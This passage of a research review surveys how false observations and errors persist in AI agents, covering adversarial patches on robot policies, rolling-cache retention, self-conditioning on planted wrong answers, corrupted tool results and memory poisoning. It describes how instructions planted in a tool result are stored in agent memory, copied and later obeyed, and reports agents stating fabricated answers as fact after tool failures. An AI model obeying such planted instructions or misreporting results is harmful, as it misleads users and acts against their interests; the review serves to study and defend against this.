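The undisturbed robot succeeded in every episode counted here, so the step limit alone did not cause the failures. Of the 69 episodes in the last row, 25 (36%) remained recoverable after the adversarial patch and 60 (87%) after the fixed-direction errors. The recoverable share was higher after the fixed-direction errors on all ten tasks. The final results on LIBERO-Goal were similar, at 39.3% after the patch and 85.4% after the fixed-direction errors, but the gap after one chunk was only about three percentage points.

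Five chunks last two seconds, but the robots had usually been exposed to the patch for longer. The median onset on LIBERO-Long came at step 58, almost three seconds into the episode, and the patch was in view before then. This earlier exposure probably explains why recovery had already fallen to 77.9% at onset.

The controls rule out the size and persistence of the errors as sufficient explanations, but the direction of the errors could still matter. An arm command has seven components, and a random direction will seldom be the one that does the most harm to the task. The patch's errors were also fairly consistent in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between consecutive boundaries, where 1 means the same direction. A control that pushed the arm in the patch's own average direction would show whether direction explains the remaining effect. Wu and colleagues don't identify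 the mechanism.

"Recoverable" also has a narrow meaning here. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ran out of steps. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more steps, so the 36.2% reflects delay as well as lasting damage.

### Restoring the exact moment

The comparison depends on resuming a simulation from a saved moment, but the standard LIBERO snapshot was incomplete. It omitted the gripper controller's internal command, the camera image from that moment, and some variables that set the furniture's position and the scene's appearance. Without the gripper command, the first action after resuming could change by 0.148 on the normalized action scale. Some pixels differed by up to 198 out of 255 when the scene variables were missing, even though the saved physics state was identical.

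A robot resumed from such a snapshot could fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Wu and colleagues therefore also saved the missing items and checked each restored run against the original. A run restored without any changes had to repeat every action, stop at the same step and end with the same result.

### The policy has no memory of the patch

OpenVLA-OFT does not read past frames. The original OpenVLA takes a single image, and *OpenVLA* (2024) leaves observation history to future work. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives OpenVLA's history length as one. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the OFT version adds wrist-camera images and the robot's joint state, both from the current moment.

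Once the patch is gone, nothing in the policy's input is false, and no cached state or earlier output remains from the attack. The failures can only come from the changed positions of the arm, the gripper and the objects. The study therefore isolates the effect of these physical changes, which alone caused almost two thirds of the episodes to fail. The result held for the original OpenVLA too. After five chunks, it recovered in 1 of 33 episodes, compared with 14 of 33 after a random patch.

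The study can't show how a policy with a context window would perform. Such a policy would still have patched frames in its context after the patch is removed, but it would also have older, accurate frames that might help it detect the error.

Wu and colleagues also tested how quickly a defence has to take effect. They fine-tuned the policy to choose the same action with the patch in view as it would have chosen without the patch. On LIBERO-Long, switching to the fine-tuned policy one chunk after the patch appeared raised success from 7.7% to 47.4%, although the patch stayed in view. Switching after five chunks raised it to only 20.5%. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% with the one-chunk delay and to 39.3% with the five-chunk delay. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did about as well, so the delay mattered more than the training method. Each run had fewer than 30 episodes.

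### Earlier tests with a recovery period

Two slightly earlier studies also stopped a disturbance and kept measuring. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a robot arm for a while and then released it. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed the task afterwards. The cameras worked throughout, so here too the effect persisted through the state of the world, but the study had no matched controls.

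*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested Dreamer agents, which do have memory. They are recurrent policies that also learn to predict how the world will change. When every camera image in an episode was attacked, the most robust agent averaged 0.58 out of a maximum of 1 across four control tasks. It averaged 0.75 when only the first half of the episode was attacked and 0.81 when only the second half was.

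They interpret the extra harm from early attacks as a sign that false images contaminate the recurrent state. That is plausible, but a robot that falls over in the first half also loses reward in the second, whatever it remembers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of corrupted memory from those of the robot's changed physical state.

The results for scattered attacks are more informative about memory. Attacking every second frame gave 0.77, close to the result for attacking only the first half, which involves the same number of false frames. Attacking every fourth frame gave 0.94. At that rate, a transformer with K = 20 would have had about five false frames in every window. The recurrent agent seems to have corrected itself using the accurate frames in between.

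### A code that has left the cache

The second main study isolates a route that OpenVLA-OFT lacks, the rolling cache. DeLise and Cromelin showed that such a cache can in principle carry information from up to L(W−1) tokens back, and they tested whether trained language models use it this way. Their prompts introduce a secret code, continue with filler about trees, roads and weather, and end by asking for the code. The model chooses among four answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

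They compared three ways of running the same model:

- With the rolling cache, the model reads the whole prompt but keeps only the newest 512 cached positions and never recomputes them.
- With the last window, it reads only the final 512 tokens, from scratch, as in a rebuilt window.
- With the full prompt, it reads everything and keeps what its own design normally keeps.

With the full prompt, the models answered nearly perfectly throughout, so they could do the task. With only the last window, accuracy was roughly at chance once the code had dropped out. Any accuracy above chance under the rolling cache must therefore come from cached states that the model computed while the code was still available. The table reports rolling-cache accuracy from the first position at which the final token can no longer attend to the code's own entry.

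| Model | Short definition, just out of reach | Longer definition, just out of reach | Longer definition, 8 tokens further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the smallest model's 32% could be due to chance. Eight tokens were enough to lower Llama's figure from 79% to 56%.

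In a harder version, the prompt first announces that the secret will follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appear later. When the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window and fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated it from the announcement, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With a longer gap between announcement and code, Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models were close to chance. If Mistral guesses whenever it can't recover the code, a score of 39.9% means that it recovered the code about one time in five.

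The two successful models are the ones whose published designs include sliding-window attention. Training with a limited window may teach a model to pass information forward before it leaves the window, which would also help it pass errors forward. A comparison of five models that also differ in size, training and numerical precision can't settle this. The distances are tiny compared with L(W−1) for networks with dozens of layers.

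### From a harmless code to a false observation

The secret code was true, and the prompt asked for it. The cache does not distinguish true items from false ones, so a false code would presumably have persisted equally well. This suggests that dropping a false observation from a rolling cache does not guarantee that its influence has ended.

The retrieval rates do not predict how much harm a false item causes, because an agent is rarely asked to repeat it. To cause harm, the item has to change some other decision, often despite accurate observations that contradict it, and the filler in these tests did not contradict it. Low retrieval accuracy does not show that the item is harmless either, because the model's state may hold information that the model fails to use for this question but would use for another.

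Other experiments on cached states fill part of this gap. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model reasons in blocks, summarises each block and then removes it from the cache. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block and trained a classifier to read it from the cached states of a later summary, written after the block was removed. The classifier identified 26.7% of the digits in an 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-parameter model, where chance is 10%. Information can therefore leak forward even when nobody has asked the model to remember it. We don't know whether the leaked digits affect the model's behaviour, but the summaries' cached states as a whole clearly do. Recomputing them without the removed block, with each summary's wording unchanged, cut accuracy on a set of competition problems from 66.1% to 50.8%.

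In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing corruption by using histories that state a fact and later replace it. They hid the old record before asking for the current answer. They also tested contaminated later states and shifted positions separately, two possible causes of error that the number test by Li and colleagues had combined. With Qwen3-32B, hiding the old record gave 84.2% correct answers. Recomputing the later states at their original positions raised this to 95.7%, while moving the existing states gave 82.5%. Leftover traces of the old fact, rather than the shift in positions, had been causing wrong answers.

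The same traces helped the model answer questions about the past. Recomputing cut accuracy on those questions from 82.3% to 44.8%, so cleaning a cache this thoroughly can remove good information along with the bad.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct test with false content. A typical prompt allows the model to cancel an order only if its status is "pending". When Li changed the status by replacing only that field's cached entries, most models still acted on the old status, because later tokens already held the conclusion. Li then copied states that held the opposite conclusion into an otherwise consistent cache, and the models followed those states even though they could still read the status that contradicted them. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning before deciding went back to the corrected field and decided correctly.

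### The missing experiment

The patch study measures the world route in a policy without memory, and the cache studies measure stored states in models that don't act. No experiment yet measures every route in one agent. Such an experiment would need an agent that reads its own past, as the robot policy in *MemoryVLA++* (2026) is designed to do. To measure the cached route, the agent would also need to keep states between steps.

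Suppose a robot with K = 20 and a rolling cache sees one false image at step 40. At step 45 the researcher saves everything and continues from five versions of that moment:

| Robot and objects | Policy's memory | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| As the error left them | Unchanged | All |
| As the error left them | False image hidden | Cached states, past actions, world |
| As the error left them | False image hidden, later states recomputed | Past actions, world |
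| As the error left them | The same, with past actions taken from an undisturbed run | World |
| As in an undisturbed run | Unchanged | Memory only |

Across the first four rows, the difference in success between neighbouring rows estimates how much each route contributes. These estimates depend on the order in which the routes are closed, because two routes may each be enough to cause the failure, and closing only one would then appear to have no effect. The fifth row helps detect such cases. In the first four rows, accurate images of the wrong place remain in the window and count as part of the world route.

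Most of the parts needed for these experiments already exist. The replay check from the patch study would have to cover the cache as well as the simulator. Recomputing at fixed positions avoids the damage caused by shifting them. Repeating the five runs with later starting points would show how the corruption's effect through each route fades, and a larger step limit would distinguish slow robots from stuck ones.

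The fourth row is the hardest to interpret because its action history no longer matches the images, and that mismatch could cause errors by itself. A language model's past outputs are easier to swap because a researcher can write correct and incorrect versions of the same answer and leave the rest of the context unchanged.

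## Experiments on language models that read their own errors

A language-model agent's context includes its own earlier answers, some of which are wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rewrote these answers and found that models make more errors when their context contains earlier ones. They called this effect self-conditioning.

### A running sum with planted errors

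The task is deliberately easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right reply is −7.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Otherwise, one error would make every later answer count as wrong, even if the model made no further errors.

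The experiments tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn kept falling as the runs went on. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers were tested separately, so the errors came from keeping a running total.

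Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with errors. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop from turn 1 is due to length. The histories are equally long, so any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to the errors.

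Both effects appeared, but greater model size largely solved only the length problem, at least for 100 turns. With an error-free history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The same models got steadily worse as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing a pattern. Training teaches a language model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is fairly likely. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at it. That would explain why size doesn't help, although the experiment shows only that the errors matter.

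### Reasoning first, or forgetting quickly

One of the two remedies that worked was to use models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. With this "thinking" mode on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely text. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers. The user's messages were still in the context, unaltered, so a model could recalculate the total from them. An agent cannot recover this way if its only record of a fact is false.

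Weaker forms of reasoning helped less. Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still deteriorated, though this is hard to test fairly because a planted wrong answer contradicts the correct reasoning above it. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 early on but used up its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

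The other remedy was a short sliding window. The fewer past turns Gemma3 12B could read, the better it did. A short window suits the running-sum task because the next total depends only on the last total, the dictionary and the new word, but it wouldn't suit an agent that must keep obeying a restriction given in turn 3.

Even in this task, truncating the context to a short window reduces new errors but can make an old one permanent. If the last total is off by 10, every later total will be off by 10 even if the model adds perfectly, because the words it would need to rebuild the total are no longer in the window.

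The researchers also looked at more realistic tasks, searching published, annotated failures of language-model agents for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. Such runs made up an estimated 48% or so of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (research questions that need tools). These estimates rest on hand judgements of failed runs, with no edited histories for comparison, so they cannot show whether an agent repeated a mistake because it read the mistake or because the original cause was still present.

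### A wrong count, copied forward

A false value can also persist without reducing the model's accuracy at each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a running count, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag a duplicate instead. Its answers stayed in its context. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong.

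Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own past lines, around step 100, to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false count and had not corrected it 20 steps later. Each new count was exactly one more than the last, so those steps would all be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. Inheriting a wrong value is different from making new errors at a higher rate, and an agent can do both.

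When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Serval also tested reminders under a harsher condition, in which a block of irrelevant text came before each record:

| Added before each message | Runs with a wrong count within 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block, then neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
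| Irrelevant block, then the true count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error did not reliably correct the count. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, four returned and stayed correct, and four returned but later went wrong again. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. The repeated reminder came from the experimenter, who knew the true count. A deployed agent would need its own reliable source for that count.

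The results with irrelevant blocks also weaken the length explanation, because the damage didn't increase with the length of the block. The block in the table enlarged the prompt at step 100 by about 14%, and the count failed in every run over the full 400 steps. A shorter block, which enlarged the prompt by about 7%, broke the count much earlier, at a median of step 18 rather than step 114. Errors in the codes and sums did not clearly increase under either block. Serval first attributed the earlier failures to the content of the shorter block, but withdrew this explanation after an equally long list of irrelevant codes did about as much harm.

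### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Errors can enter a model's context in ordinary conversation without an experimenter planting them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. If the model answers "three hours" before the user mentions that two melt every 15 minutes, its context now contains a wrong answer.

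Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by 39% on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Putting all the pieces in one message kept 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explained little of the drop. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest, partly because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

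*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes models' poor performance in multi-turn conversation to a gap between what users express and what models understand, not a lack of capability. That gap is probably part of the cause, but in an experiment by Laban and colleagues, something in the earlier conversation still lowered scores after a step that should have closed it. They ended some conversations by restating every piece of the instructions. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no conversation before it.

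Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models' own replies caused their scores to fall when an instruction was broken up. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Breaking up the instruction had lowered scores by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the replies raised the average final score only from 0.550 to 0.577, so on average the models' own words explain a small part of the loss.

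That average combines large effects in both directions. About half of the failed conversations succeeded after the replacement, and 15% of the successful ones failed. Performance improved by 0.223 on tasks that required software tools. It fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies held useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies.

Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and at least one replacement helped in 64% of them. Some of those gains are luck, because rerunning a conversation can change its outcome even with no edit. In a smaller test against unedited reruns, the average gain was 0.085. The effect of a replacement had almost no correlation with how far back the reply was (−0.005), so the harm from an old reply did not fade with distance in these fairly short conversations.

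*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that in real conversations, keeping only the latest exchange, or reducing each earlier reply to one sentence, often preserved the quality of answers with about an eighth of the context. More than a third of users' later messages made sense without any history.

### Is it the errors or the length?

Li and colleagues also checked whether their replacement helped merely by shortening the context. In 264 conversations, the one-word reply raised the score by 0.069. Repeating the word to match the original reply's word count raised the score by 0.068, though the two replies may still have differed in tokens.

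*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) compares contexts that differ by a single token, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether chess is a sport. The experimenter sets that answer, and the model then answers a different question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In all 22 open models tested, with thinking off, the first answer shifted the second. Context length can't explain the shift, since only one token changed. Removing one direction from the model's internal vectors left at most 17% of the effect.

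In Armstrong's results, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others, and in one model, changing the system prompt reversed many of these effects. This complicates the idea that models simply continue a pattern. Because these were opinion questions, the results also don't show that one error makes later errors more likely.

Copying is easier to see when the question stays the same. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question after a fabricated history in which they had already answered it wrongly. In three open models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five. On a set of graduate-level science questions, when the history contained the same wrong answer five times, seven open models repeated it in 65–94% of their mistakes. With three wrong options, chance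 would be about 33%. The experimenters picked the planted answer at random, so it wasn't one the model was already inclined to choose.

Nam and colleagues trained models on histories with planted errors. After wrong earlier answers, these models were 43% more accurate than models given the same training without the errors. The training did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

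Length alone seems to do some harm. Sinha and colleagues observed this in smaller models whose histories contained no errors. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context made two reasoning models check their work less often, even when they continued from the same partial reasoning with and without it. Length therefore explains some of the harm, but it can't account for effects that appear when length is fixed.

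### Reasoning models given wrong drafts

Thinking protected the Qwen3 models in the running sum, but other tests are less reassuring. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a failed solution to a problem, told them to verify it and then asked for a new one. Most of the drafts came from other models. These are the percentages of correct answers on problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions:

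| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on the 2024 editions of the same competitions. The sets are small, with 13 and 21 problems, although each model attempted every problem 16 times. GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half its accuracy. It got worse with each round of revising its own solutions, but taking a majority vote over separate attempts improved its accuracy.

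Correct drafts generally improved performance, so the added length wasn't the main problem. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. When the models themselves concluded that the draft was wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. In an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after reading a failed draft resembled that draft more than attempts made without one did.

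The results may differ from those of the running-sum experiment because of how much the models engaged with the error. The Qwen3 models ignored their past totals, while Cheng and colleagues' prompt required their models to study the draft. An agent that debugs its own code also has to study what it wrote.

Errors can also arise within a model's own reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes tests that altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected it in 27% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. With simpler, rule-based sorting of the same outputs, the last figure was 43%, so these shares are approximate.

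### False results from tools

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in controlled ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and finished correctly in 19–68% of cases, depending on the agent. In 6–26%, they stated a wrong answer as fact. Typically, the agent accepted the faulty data when it first read it, then built on it. Adding a monitor that checked the agent's claims against the tool outputs and flagged what to fix raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%.

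*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) isolates the observation more strictly, since the experimenters change nothing except the false tool result. Performance partly recovered when false results came early and accurate evidence could follow.

However, models often fail to reject a corrupted result even when they have the evidence to do so. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from web search, a code executor and a helper model, and none consistently resisted all three. Some models questioned a result and mentioned the correct value, but then reported the corrupted one.

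*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through the records of agent runs that had gone wrong. In 68 of them, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before its effects became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. Across all the runs studied, something prompted a response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the false state. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, so the problem returned in another form. Because the sample includes only runs that went wrong, it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

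### Why per-step reliabilities can't simply be multiplied

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. At p = 0.99, the chance is 37% for 100 steps, and it falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues derive this formula assuming that p is constant, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself. Their experiment shows that the first two assumptions fail.

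The size and direction of the resulting mistake depend on how someone measures p. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps while its history is clean and on 10% after its first error. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%, because the higher rate applies only after an error. But over many 100-step runs, it averages 4.3 errors per run. Using that average error rate as p gives 0.957^100, or a 1.2% chance of a flawless run, which is about one-thirtieth of the true value.

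The opposite mistake, testing the model only on clean histories, is more dangerous. An engineer who does this measures a 1% error rate and, assuming errors are independent, expects 98% of runs to have no more than three errors, when only 50% do. Most agents can survive a few errors, so what happens after the first one matters a great deal.

Per-step guarantees that assume a correct history can be multiplied to bound the chance of a flawless run, but they don't apply after the first error. Even before any error occurs, the error rate may change as the history grows. In Serval's ledger, counting only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate of mistakes in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% afterwards. The later rate is based on five errors, and the later steps included harder duplicates. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers,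 lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

Sampling several answers and taking a vote runs into the same problem when every sample reads the same context. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to a multiple-choice question and measured their entropy, which is 2 bits if all four options are equally common and 0 if the model always picks the same one. For Gemma-2-2B, entropy fell from 0.89 bits with no history to 0.14 after five planted wrong answers and 0.003 after ten, at which point fifty votes contain hardly more information than one.

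## Benchmarks and field reports of corrupted long-term memory

The wrong answers in those experiments stayed within one conversation. An agent's summaries, saved notes and database of facts about the user can reintroduce a false item days after it has left the context window. Security researchers call planting false or hostile content in these records memory poisoning, but false content also gets into them without an attack.

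### How an observation becomes a memory

The delivery robot's false report of a doorway on the left can leave the context window and return after being written to long-term memory, rewritten, stored and retrieved.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that can trigger a write to memory: an explicit instruction to remember something, a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful, compaction when the context fills up, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. A model then rewrites the report, perhaps as "the storeroom is through the doorway on the left", and the system stores that sentence. When someone sends the robot to the storeroom the next morning, the system retrieves the sentence because it resembles the request, and puts it in the new context.

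The rewritten sentence has lost the word "reported". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text in another voice, which can change which claims seem settled. If the system keeps only the summary, the loss is permanent. *KVMem* (2026) represents summarization as a function C that can map two different histories to the same summary, so that C(H1) = C(H2). A working camera and a broken one can both lead to the storeroom sentence, and the sentence alone can't show which camera it came from. The context window, by contrast, held the earlier images of blank wall.

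An agent that summarises repeatedly is partly a recurrent policy, because it builds each summary from the one before. However, old items need not fade at a steady rate. A model may drop a sentence from the next summary or copy it word for word through a hundred summaries.

### False entries that nobody planted

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), Min and Chen checked whether the entries in such summaries had a source. They ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in a simulated set of apps, using GPT-5.6 Luna both to act and to write the summaries. An automatic judge then searched the tool outputs and the previous summary for a source for each of 26,881 summary entries. It found no source for 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact identifiers and 67.7% of the open to-do items. The judge was strict, so these shares are upper limits.

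Of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three entries contradicted a tool output. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary's to-do item was only to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

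Agents also follow summary entries in successful runs, so this count alone doesn't show that the entries caused the failures. A second experiment is more convincing. When Min and Chen deleted the entries without a source before the agent could read them, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1–8.9%, depending on the benchmark and model.

Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% appeared three summaries later. If 20.5% survived each time, less than 1% would remain after three summaries, so an entry that survives once is much more likely than a new one to survive the next summary, unless the model is inventing the same entry again. Each summary still contained about four unsupported entries because the model kept adding new ones.

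The filter would not catch the error about the robot's doorway, because the sentence about the storeroom has a source. It comes from the vision software's incorrect report, which is a tool output.

Summaries also lose accurate information that might have limited the damage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summarising models kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. A summary could drop the instruction "Stay out of the storeroom" but keep the doorway. Accurate observations can also become false memories when the world changes. The same review describes memory stores that add entries but never delete any. After earlier facts reversed, agents with these stores did worse than agents with no memory, while revoking contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

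### Claims that lose their source

An agent could treat a stored claim with suitable caution if it knew where the claim came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories keep this information, using 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states something, such as where they live. In the other, the same claim comes only from a third party, a tool or the assistant, and the user never endorses it. Seven memory-writing methods, each run with seven models, then turned the histories into memories.

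On average, they dropped 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2% with their source, and stored 17.8% in a form that implied more authority than the source had. Of the 49 combinations, 48 stored at least some claims in this last form, and the other stored none of the unendorsed claims.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a memory that lacked a named source and a task that depended on it. The agents did not distinguish claims the user had endorsed from claims the user had never endorsed, acting on them 49.4% and 50.3% of the time, respectively. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the rate for unendorsed claims only to 40.5%, but a separate label specifying what the claim could authorise lowered it to 5.8%.

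In a test that ran from conversation to action, one model took the forbidden action in 16.9% of cases, much lower than 50.3%, mainly because it had dropped most of the unendorsed claims before they could do harm. The claims in these tests could be true, so the figures measure loss of provenance rather than false belief. The same loss can help corrupted observations persist.

### The original entry and its copies

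Someone who finds a false memory can delete it, but by then the agent may have written other entries based on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced both the false memories and the entries based on them through five memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of 3 to 35 tasks, each in a fresh session, using office, travel, banking or chat tools. The researchers planted an instruction in one tool result in the first session and nothing after that. The memory system retrieved memories before each later session and wrote new ones afterwards.

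Yang and colleagues call it persistence when a later session retrieves an entry from the first session, and propagation when it retrieves an entry created or rewritten after the first session. Propagation can occur, for example, when the agent obeys the instruction in session 3 and session 4 retrieves the record of what it did. A language model judged whether each retrieved entry contained the instruction in full, in paraphrase or in part.

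The last three columns of the table divide up the sessions that retrieved bad content:

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved bad content | Original only | Copies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% |

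The original entry accounted for most of the effect in every system. But at least one copy was present in 18% to 40% of these sessions, so deleting the original just before such a session would not have removed all the bad content. Deleting it early would help more, since the copies come from later sessions. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so an entry cannot be copied merely because the agent read it. A system without that precaution might accumulate copies faster.

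The agent carried out the instruction in only 14% to 24% of the sessions that retrieved it. Yang and colleagues then had another model reword the instruction to suit each memory system. With the new wording, copies appeared in an average of 50% of the sessions that retrieved bad content, up from 28%, and the share of later tasks affected in Letta rose from 15% to 46%. The researchers suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like established practice. The new wording may also have been more persuasive, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

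In all five systems, the reworded instruction succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where it first appeared. With A-MEM, it succeeded 44% of the time in later tasks and 19% in the first session. A test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the harm. The original wording was more dangerous in the first session than in later tasks.

In longer series that mixed all four kinds of task, the effect weakened in four systems as more sessions passed. In Letta, the instruction still affected about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, because Letta keeps a core block of memory permanently in the context. When the researchers first filled the memory stores with about 48 harmless conversations, the instruction no longer affected any later task in Letta. In Memora it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of runs contained at least one affected task. The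 share of runs matters more for an agent that can make an irreversible payment, because a single affected task could cause the loss.

### What the success rates measure

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success of 50.46% in their own benchmark. This is how often a planted instruction ended up in memory, whether or not the agent ever acted on it. For the cases where it did, they opened a new session with a related request, and the agent's behaviour reflected the instruction 41.05% of the time. Both averages combine two very different agents:

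| Agent | Stored the instruction | Acted on it later, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% | about 43% |

The last column multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software around the model, though the figures might differ with other models.

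Dash and colleagues also tried four detectors designed to catch hostile instructions. The best caught 68% of the attacks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught only 43% of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records, as accidental sensor errors also would.

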